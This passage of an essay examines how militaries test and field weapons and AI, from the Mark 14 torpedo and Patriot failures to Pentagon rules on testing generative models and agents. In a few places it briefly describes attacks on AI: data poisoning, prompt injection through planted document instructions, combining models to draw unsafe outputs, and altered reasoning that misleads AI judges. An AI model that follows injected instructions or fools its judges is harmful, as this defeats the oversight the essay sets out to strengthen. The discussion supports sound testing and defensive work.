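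The case for speed gets much stronger if engineers can repair the system in the field. Suppose the fielded version would also reach 80 per cent after six months. Both choices then lead to the same system at the same time, but fielding early adds six months of use at 50 per cent. That extra use is worthwhile if a failure does less harm than a success does good, however long the need lasts. This is roughly the situation Hegseth has in mind.

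But the result depends heavily on how quickly field repairs happen. Repairs might take 12 months instead of six because soldiers are busy and their reports get lost. If they do, and the need lasts at least that long, early fielding is better only when the harm from a failure is less than a quarter of the benefit from a success. Slow repair is a realistic worry, since the Army took more than ten years to act on the trouble with its Apache and Shadow pairing.

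The example also assumes that somebody already knows the success rate is 50 per cent. A short test to measure the rate can therefore be worth doing even when a long wait for repairs is not, and much of the argument about testing does not distinguish between the two.

By these criteria, Ukraine's two-week approvals make sense for cheap drones with human pilots. Little is lost when one fails, the need is urgent, and units fly so many that they soon learn what goes wrong.

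Missile defence is close to the opposite. Real attacks are rare, so crews learn little from use, and the need lasts for decades. If an interceptor fails and a city is hit, the city would also have been hit with no interceptor. The extra harm from fielding a system that does not work comes from relying on it, for instance by leaving troops within range or neglecting other defences, and from shooting at the wrong aircraft. The Army also gave up little by waiting for THAAD's redesign, because a system that had missed six times out of six was worth almost nothing in the field.

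A cheap drone that picks its own targets needs much more testing than its price suggests. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the drone is worth using only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29 successful trials in a row, whereas five would be enough to establish that it is right more than half the time. A drone maker could fly 29 trials in a few days, though the results would apply only to conditions like those on the test range. By contrast, each THAAD trial needed a target missile that the Pentagon was struggling to build.

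## What has happened when weapons were fielded before their faults were found or fixed?

Fielding a weapon early works if its users notice the faults and somebody repairs them soon. In most of the cases below, at least one of those steps failed, sometimes for lack of testing and sometimes after tests had found the fault. The best-documented failures do not involve modern AI, and the oldest involves no software. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review) that the history of military software still applies to military AI, because AI is software too and the Pentagon may repeat old mistakes in buying it.

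### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo at the start of the Second World War. It was supposed to run beneath an enemy ship and explode when a sensor detected the hull's magnetic field. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war. Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied them, had a small budget. Its exercise torpedoes carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor. They passed under the target ships as planned, and the bureau counted that as success.

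In combat the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. These faults hid one another. A torpedo that passed well below a ship or blew up early never hit it, so the contact exploder's fault didn't show. When captains corrected for the depth, they got many more premature explosions and duds.

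The bureau at first blamed the captains, and some lost their commands. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Australia and measured the height of the holes to see how deep they ran. The bureau disputed his results and did not confirm the fault until August, according to the Naval Submarine League. By the time of Lockwood's tests, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, and had sunk very little. Lockwood's staff explained the duds by dropping ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, where seven failed to go off. Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who reckoned that it took 21 months of war to isolate the three main defects and that submariners found and fixed each one despite the bureau's opposition.

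More testing would clearly have helped. At Cox's price, 20 live shots before the war would have cost about $3 million in today's money, while the 800 torpedoes cost nearly $130 million. But the Navy would have had to repeat the shots after each repair, because one fault hid the next. It skipped the tests to save money and torpedoes, not because it was in a hurry. Hegseth's view that a force learns by fielding gets some support here, since the users found every fault, but they could not get the organisation that owned the design to believe them.

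### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and ignores everything outside that area. The prediction depends on the time since start-up, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted into a less exact number, because its registers held only 24 bits. The conversion lost about 0.0034 seconds for every hour of running, and the search area drifted away from the target:

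| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot's radar was looking in the wrong place after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. Engineers had designed the system to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and operate for only a few hours at each site, so they had little reason to expect such a long run.

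On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Engineers corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, but it did not say how long was too long. The system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, so the Israeli figures implied a limit of about 20 hours, but nobody calculated it. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

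The software may have been late both because wartime transport held it up, as Army officials told GAO, and because specialists did not treat the upgrade as urgent. Ding puts more weight on the second reason, saying the specialists doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long.

A day-long endurance test before the war would probably have exposed the fault, and the Army did run an endurance test afterwards. But by mid-February 1991, more testing would only have delayed the fix. The crew needed either faster delivery of the corrected software or a warning that specified how long the system could run safely. American commanders had also refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army learned of the problem only because Israeli commanders used the recorders.

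### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By 2003 the Patriot missile system had an automatic mode in which it fired unless a person stopped it. The Army had trained crews to trust the system, which encouraged automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny). During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification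 equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

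Commanders then improvised a safeguard that contributed to the next death. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. There was no enemy missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

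After that, the Air Force let Patriots fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for it to give that authorisation, and Hawley judges that the decision took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

More tests of the same kind would probably not have prevented the shootdowns. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and later operational tests produced similar incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley's account suggests that people had identified quite a few of the Patriot's faults, although *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites it as a system "whose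 failure modes no one has mapped", and as a warning against fielding new language models within 30 days. That warning still applies, but identifying faults protects people only if someone has the money and authority to act on them.

A test range could not have measured the risk directly either. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Testers would have needed about 60,000 flights in a row without a shootdown to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was no higher than that. The practical alternative is to measure a more common problem that leads to shootdowns, such as how often friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves, which the exercises had already revealed as a problem.

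### The USS McCain collision

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died, and the ship did not return to operations for nearly three years, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. A year before the collision, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touch screens, partly so that fewer sailors could run the bridge.

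Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters at ProPublica, reconstructed what happened. The navigation system had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering, and the captain no longer trusted its automated functions. He put it into backup mode for more direct control. Backup mode removed a safeguard that required two sailors to confirm any transfer of steering. When he split steering and speed between two sailors, steering went to the wrong one, and neither noticed the small green text showing who had it. In the confusion, the controls for the two propellers also became separated, so an order to slow down slowed only one of them, and the ship swung left.

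Investigators found no malfunction, so the software might have passed a test against its specification. Trials with ordinary sailors would have been more useful. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and Ding notes that the Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. Senior officers had not learned of the problem despite the system's years in service. The first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011, but the Navy's database of ship problems contained no report mentioning it until after the collision. When accidental taps moved the rudder, technicians simply disabled the touch screen.

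The design was only part of the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* lists the use of backup mode as a contributing factor. Better training might have prevented the collision even with the same screens, so this case is weaker evidence about development than the Patriot shootdowns.

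### Switchblades and drone boats

The Switchblade is a small American drone that loiters over an area and then dives into its target. Steckler reports that limits in its initial testing left it unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed. Testing it against heavy jamming would have helped, but the results would soon have gone out of date because both sides keep changing their jammers. Its performance in Ukraine seems to have had little effect on later purchases. Switchblades, at roughly $100,000 each, made up most of the drones that the Replicator programme had delivered by August 2025, although the maker may have improved them by then.

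The US Navy's drone boats failed in trials, before anyone depended on them in combat. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it and over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error. Tests are meant to expose such problems, and these incidents would count against the Navy's approach only if it fielded the boats without fixing the causes.

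### Ding's theory and the Kabul airlift

Scholars usually explain military accidents with one of two theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and tightly linked that a small mishap spreads before anyone understands it. According to high reliability theory, experienced operators and a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding argues that scholars who apply these theories to military software start their analysis too late, after the system is in service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions were made during concept development.

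Ding's own explanation concerns the order of the work. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system in sequence. Users have little say until near the end. Ding argues that developers who work this way build confusing interfaces and miss faults that appear only when people use the system in unexpected ways, as at Dhahran. By the time users point out a fault, it is often too late or too expensive to change the design. He says this happened with the Patriot's identification problems.

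His clearest example of a bad interface is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to calculate this during combat from altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had pushed unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing this rate. He recalled that the Navy responded to the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

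Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Planners scheduled the flights with a tool that Kessel Run, the Air Force's in-house software unit, had developed in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. The operation grew to 2,627 flights, which overloaded the software and caused outages. Kessel Run installed several fixes within 12 hours.

The engineers rehearsed those changes in a separate test environment first, while liaison officers asked the planners what they needed, so Kessel Run gives little reason to test less. Nor do the Patriot shootdowns make a good case for adding one more test at the end, because earlier tests had found the danger and the Army fielded the system anyway. If Ding is right, the most useful reform is to have ordinary users try a system while its design can still change, then test it again after each revision. This fits GAO's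 finding that schedules slipped less in programmes that tested a prototype before settling the detailed design.

Still, one 17-day operation is weak evidence that this approach makes software safer. The tool did break down, and Ding acknowledges that the stakes were lower than in his other cases, since a scheduling error might have left an aircraft without a refueling tanker and forced it to land elsewhere. He also doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command and control. The Patriot also complicates the theory, because the Army revised its software six times during the 1991 conflict, partly in response to user reports, and the clock correction still arrived a day late.

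### What a fair comparison would need

Supporters of faster fielding can object that these are famous failures, chosen because they went wrong. Ding picked accidents that other scholars had already used to illustrate the rival theories. That is a reasonable way to compare explanations, but it cannot show how often waterfall development leads to accidents, because he does not count the systems built the same way that never hurt anyone. The McCain's navigation system had itself run on other destroyers for years without a major incident.

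The Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 looks very different when measured per engagement than per sortie. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but in one of them an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. They also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The automation that contributed to three airmen's deaths may have saved more people on the ground, and Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm human operators.

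A fair comparison would include every weapon that a force fielded over some period, whether or not it failed. Researchers would need to know how much and what kind of testing each weapon had received, and how heavily troops used it. They would also have to allow for the effects of war, when armed forces have most reason to cut tests and also use their weapons hardest. Hurried weapons might therefore have more accidents even if the missing tests made no difference. The hardest part would be estimating how many people died for lack of a useful weapon that was still being tested, because late deliveries are rarely investigated the way shootdowns are.

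The benefits of a fielded weapon can be hard to measure. The Army's project manager claimed that Patriots had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds in 1991, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this assessment did not support it, so it is unclear how many lives the hurried wartime changes to the Patriot saved. The LUCAS drone's value in combat is also uncertain.

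Caution has also led to deaths. In 1923 seven American destroyers ran aground at high speed during a night exercise, and the US Navy then sharply cut back realistic night training. Japan kept training at night despite the danger. Cox writes that American cruisers were unprepared for night fighting in the Solomon Islands campaign and suffered severely from Japanese torpedoes.

Japan's torpedoes also came from a willingness to accept danger. The American and British navies had experimented with torpedoes that used compressed oxygen, but largely gave up because the oxygen was hazardous. Japan persisted through several accidental explosions, and by 1935 had a torpedo that could travel 22 nautical miles. These torpedoes sank seven US cruisers and nine destroyers during the war, and more than 3,100 American sailors died. They also endangered Japanese ships, and at the Battle of Midway the cruiser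 *Mikuma* suffered fatal damage when her own torpedoes exploded. But Japan had spent more than a decade developing the weapon, with extensive live firings against target ships. Its navy accepted danger to its own crews to train and test realistically, while the US Navy cut back on night training and never tried its production torpedoes on a real target.

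## Can AI that changes every few weeks be tested in time?

Tests of military AI often take longer to prepare than to run. Software that picks out vehicles in recorded drone video can process thousands of test images overnight, so testers could repeat the test after every update. It takes much longer to collect images that resemble the next war, label each one correctly, and find soldiers to use the tool under pressure. For AI agents that plan and act over many steps, testers have not yet agreed on what counts as a correct result.

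### What testers do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how operational testers should examine AI. For a tool that finds tanks in drone video, testers begin by defining where and how troops will use it, including the terrain, weather, altitude, cameras and enemy vehicles. If they define the job as desert surveillance, a commander in a snowy forest can learn very little from a passing result.

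Testers then choose how to measure the tool's performance. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, overstates performance when tanks are rare, because a tool that never reported a tank would still be right most of the time. Testers also measure precision and recall. If the tool flags 100 objects as tanks and 90 of them are tanks, its precision is 90 per cent. If the video contained 150 tanks, the tool found 90 of them, so its recall is 60 per cent. Precision matters most to a commander worried about bombing tractors by mistake, and recall to one worried about an ambush by tanks the tool missed.

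Testers usually learn more from measuring a distance or a time than from recording a pass or a fail. If they only count misses, a missile that lands one metre from its target counts the same as one that lands 500 metres away. DOT&E found that continuous measures, such as distance and time, can cut the number of trials by half or more.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, so they use experimental design to choose a sample. Four factors with three settings each, such as three kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen trials are enough to include every pair of settings from different factors. This works if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault, but it can easily miss a fault that appears only with snow, dusk and a particular camera together.

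The manual also requires an independent set of test images that shares none with the training data, and testers must keep it from the developers. The set should include unfamiliar scenes and faulty inputs as well as typical ones.

Next, testers attack the system as an enemy would. They might corrupt its training data, which engineers call poisoning, or disguise a vehicle so that the system misses it. Random trials are a poor substitute because an enemy deliberately looks for conditions in which the system fails.

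Testers then check whether ordinary operators using the tool can predict what it will do, notice when it is outside the conditions it was built for, and step in. Even a tool whose flags are right 90 per cent of the time is dangerous if operators treat every flag as certain.

Testing continues after the AI is fielded. The programme manager must decide beforehand which changes will trigger a new test. Testers must help detect drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that makes old results less relevant, and support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

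### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool succeeds with probability *R* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers who want 90 per cent confidence choose *n* so that a tool with reliability *R* would get through without a failure at most 10 per cent of the time:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.10, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.10) ÷ ln(*R*)

For 95 per cent reliability, this is −2.303 ÷ −0.0513, or 44.9, so testers need 45 trials with no failures. For 99 per cent it is 229.1, so they need 230.

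| Reliability to establish | Clean trials for 90% confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The documentation for reliability, a Python software library, uses the last of these figures as a worked example.

A 90 per cent confidence level means that a tool below the standard would pass the test no more than one time in ten. It is not the probability that a particular tool is good. Good tools can also fail the test, since one that is 99 per cent reliable has a 36 per cent chance of at least one failure in 45 trials. Testers can reduce that risk by running 77 trials and allowing one failure, which supports the same claim of 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. The good tool then passes 82 per cent of the time instead of 64.

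These calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Forty-five successes in daylight don't support a claim about performance at night. Consecutive frames from one video are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

With many machines, engineers can reasonably infer performance between the conditions they have tested. An engine that runs well at 10°C and at 30°C will probably run at 20°C. Such inferences are less reliable with machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model's sensitivity to small input changes, among other things, makes it hard to generalise from particular tests.

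Spreading the trials over more conditions helps, but it leaves fewer trials for each. If testers divide 45 trials equally among nine conditions, one of which is fog, and the system passes all five fog trials, they can say with 90 per cent confidence only that it is at least 63 per cent reliable in fog.

Testers still need to look at each condition separately, as the misleading average for the Navy helicopter system showed. Its testers had varied the type of boat, the way it moved, the sea and the daylight. DOT&E did not publish the hit rates, but an invented example shows how a passing average can hide a failure. If the requirement is 80 per cent and crews hit with 30 of 32 shots in easy conditions and 3 of 8 in hard ones, the system passes with an average of 82.5 per cent, even though it hits only 37.5 per cent of the time in hard conditions.

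DOT&E says the Navy system's weakness would have gone unnoticed if the office had not pushed for a fuller statistical analysis. The trials had already taken place, and the analysis required no more flights.

A clean test record also applies only to the version that was tested. If a drone's software changes every month, making 230 new test flights for each version means nearly eight a day. Testers can save a lot of work by running the old and new versions on the same images from recorded video, a form of what the manual calls differential testing. If the two versions give different results on 40 of 3,000 images, analysts need to examine only those 40 to learn whether the update raised or lowered accuracy on that set. This method misses mistakes that both versions make, and the images must still resemble what the enemy is doing now.

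### General-purpose models and vendors' benchmarks

These methods suit a tool built for one task. The 2024 manual excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, until testing procedures for it matured. The 2025 guidebook left generative AI to later editions. The Pentagon now wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release.

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses for testers to sample. A staff officer may ask the same chatbot to summarise a report and then to rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry point out that such models' reliability varies enormously by task, so a good score on summaries is weak evidence that a model will rank targets well.

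They also criticise the Pentagon for relying on vendors' own benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. These are useful for ruling out weak models, since they are available on release day and the vendor knows its model best. But the vendor has an interest in the result, and its benchmark may be little like the military task. A vendor's own test also can't replace a dataset that testers have kept from the vendor.

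In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven Smart System identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures, the most recent public ones according to Kane and Chaudhry, are too old to show how Maven performs today. The Pentagon has no independent benchmarking system that would show whether the gap has closed.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 partly addresses this problem. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that military organisations must verify that an AI tool's performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment and monitor them during use. They must also treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. This is better than relying on the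 vendor's claims, but an organisation that wants a tool is not fully independent when it evaluates that tool.

### Testing agents

An AI agent breaks a goal into steps and uses software tools to carry them out. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether existing methods could fulfil promises like this.

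Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices. Testers assume, for example, that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, that repeated trials are comparable, that the system stays the same until somebody declares a change, and that components which work separately will work together. They conclude that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

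In one of their invented scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with what the sensors detected, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The agent's behaviour gradually changes as its memory fills, but the software version stays the same, so nothing triggers a retest.

In another example, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different timetables. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two real models and got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, though each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

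Long tasks are also less reliable than their individual steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. A real agent sometimes corrects its mistakes, so testers have to run whole tasks repeatedly to measure how often the agent succeeds.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. They can approve an agent for a stated role in stated conditions, just as developers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather a car can handle. Testers might approve an agent to propose supply routes but not to assign combat units. But battlefields are harder to describe in advance than roads, and military agents, unlike self-driving cars, usually face opponents who are trying to make them fail.

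Testers can also grade the steps an agent takes, not just its final answer, since it may take an unsafe action on the way to an acceptable plan. Using another AI model as the judge is cheaper but less dependable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

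A separate program can check each of the most dangerous actions against fixed rules and block it unless someone has authorised it. Testers can verify these rules more easily than they can verify an agent's judgment, but the rules protect only against actions that somebody thought to prohibit.

The paper's most useful proposal is probably that test evidence should expire. A named official would be responsible for what testers could not establish, and approval would lapse after defined changes or a measured shift in behaviour. One way to detect such a shift is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically give it the same live inputs as the agent in service. If the two give different answers, the agent in service may have changed its behaviour because of its accumulated memory.

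Richard and colleagues did not test a military agent. They inferred the problems from published methods and the known properties of agents, and many of their proposed remedies have never been tried in command and control. Classified programmes may be further ahead. The paper gives good reason to doubt any broad claim that testing has shown an agent to be safe, but it is not evidence that a particular agent will fail. It also identifies remedies for the eighth assumption, that a human operator can supervise the system, but does not assess them.

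### Security approval is a separate check

Software receives an authority to operate after a cybersecurity review of whether it would endanger the network that hosts it. Capability testing is a separate check of whether the software does its job. A secure chatbot can still report an enemy battalion that doesn't exist, and an effective targeting tool can leave a network open to hackers.

Estimates of security approval times differ. Kane and Chaudhry say that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) says that all three services routinely need three to six months or longer. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, no respondent reported a time under six months. Even three months is far too slow for a 30-day target, and a vendor may have replaced the model before it is approved.

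Some of the delay comes from repeated reviews. By law, Congress has let each service accept another's security approval, but officials often redo the whole review anyway. The Army also needs a separate assessment before software approved for its office network can run on equipment in the field.

Capability testing has a similar problem. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, notes that the services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force tool that predicts engine faults for its ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to look at the Air Force's results. The Navy would need some tests of its own because ships differ from aircraft, but a common standard would let it reuse the Air Force's results for the rest, saving time without weakening any requirement.

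Kane and Chaudhry propose that AI models that change quickly get provisional security approval by default, followed by continuous monitoring. Capability testing would remain a separate, independent check that nobody could relax to meet a deadline. They want Congress to pay for test centers at universities and federally funded research institutes. The centers would compare models with human analysts on classified data, try to deceive each new version, and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed.

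Kane and Chaudhry anticipate the objection that their proposal is just another concession to speed. They answer that the current security review examines a fixed version of software that soon changes, so continuous monitoring should protect better. This is convincing for ordinary software flaws, but security review and capability testing overlap more for language models than they suggest. In a prompt injection attack, an enemy hides instructions in a document that the model reads and then follows. This is both a security breach and a failure to do the job, and an agent that chooses its own sources is especially exposed. Faster security approval would therefore leave more for capability testers to catch.

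Kane and Chaudhry acknowledge that the Pentagon cannot currently staff the independent check. If it speeds up security approval before it builds the test centers, models will reach users sooner with no better evidence that they work.

### Continuous testing, simulation and field trials

Under continuous testing, testers join a project early and check each change as developers make it, instead of waiting for one large test near the end. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that leading companies develop products this way. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases include some of these practices, but its policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely do not.

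Schmidt and Guertin (2025) support continuous testing in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, and as the two most recent former directors of DOT&E they have no obvious wish to lower standards. They suggest that front-line units try small updates alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way. They also caution that few projects using automated tests have demonstrated real operational testing in changing battle conditions. Automated checks can run after every update, but testers still have to find out whether soldiers understand the new screen when they are tired.

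Simulation can supply trials that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. DOT&E says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible by presenting dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in open air. But Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the simulator was hard to build to a standard decision-makers could trust. They warn that simulations create false confidence unless testers check them against reality. If the simulated enemy jams the wrong frequencies, for example, even ten thousand simulated flights are of little use. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools so that programmes do not each have to build their own.

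Field trials involve the real enemy and real operators, but testers often cannot find out whether the system was right. After a strike on what software labelled a missile launcher, nobody may ever confirm what was there. Kane and Chaudhry write that no one can say how many of Maven's identifications during the 2026 Iran campaign were correct. Monitoring can record how often operators accepted its suggestions, but a high acceptance rate could result from good software or careless operators. Automatic alarms that keep adjusting to the system's recent behaviour may also fail to flag a slow decline in performance.

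Sceptics can therefore object that "continuous testing" is a euphemism for weaker standards. Unlike a final examination, it can go on without a set date or a pass mark, so a programme's managers can say that testing is still under way while troops depend on the product. The Pentagon has also been cutting its testing staff, and Schmidt and Guertin warn that it may end up with neither the people nor the automated tools to replace them.

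The objection is right about some possible programmes, but a single test before fielding is also a weak standard for software that will change the following month. Outsiders can look for a few signs of which kind of programme they are dealing with. Officials should have written down what counts as failure before troops received the system, and someone outside the programme should hold the test data. Outsiders can also ask how often the programme has withdrawn an update. If it has released dozens and never withdrawn one, probably nobody is acting on the monitoring, although its developers may be unusually good.

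Schmidt and Guertin's condition that trials be reversible is easy to meet for a planning tool, because staff can discard a bad draft, but a missile strike cannot be undone. A force could still test a new targeting model in the field by running it alongside its analysts, comparing their answers and investigating disagreements before anyone acts on the model's output. This takes analysts' time and delays any benefit from the model, but it gives testers current data from the war without risking lives on an unproven version.

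## Does testing make soldiers readier to use AI?

Some defenders of testing argue that it speeds adoption. Kane and Chaudhry write that a commander fields only what has passed a trusted test, and that operators bypass systems they distrust. If so, cutting tests to save a few months could leave the Pentagon with software that nobody uses. But Kane and Chaudhry give no data on use, and the argument holds only if testing produces evidence, that evidence gives soldiers warranted trust, trust leads them to use the system, and use brings military advantage.

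Testers can manage the first step, producing evidence, for a tool with one narrow job, but not yet for many AI agents. That evidence then has to reach the people who will use the tool, because it can't change their minds if it stays in the programme office.

### From evidence to trust

The largest relevant experiment used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through both.

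Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, describing it as extensively tested raised that rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about one more changed answer for every 60 pieces of advice. The effect came mainly from people who trusted AI more than average. The description had little effect on people who trusted AI less, which weakens the case for testing because they are the people who most need persuading.

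The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" AI was right no more often than the other one. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to being told that a system is tested, not to test results. The wording also combines testing with training, so either could have caused the effect.

Future officers responded more strongly to testing than civilians did. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. For the civilians, the two rates were almost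 the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The ratio between the tested and untested rates is more dependable than the rates themselves, because the paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups.

Cadets were also less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds. They followed it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but they can't establish this by comparing two groups that differ in many other ways.

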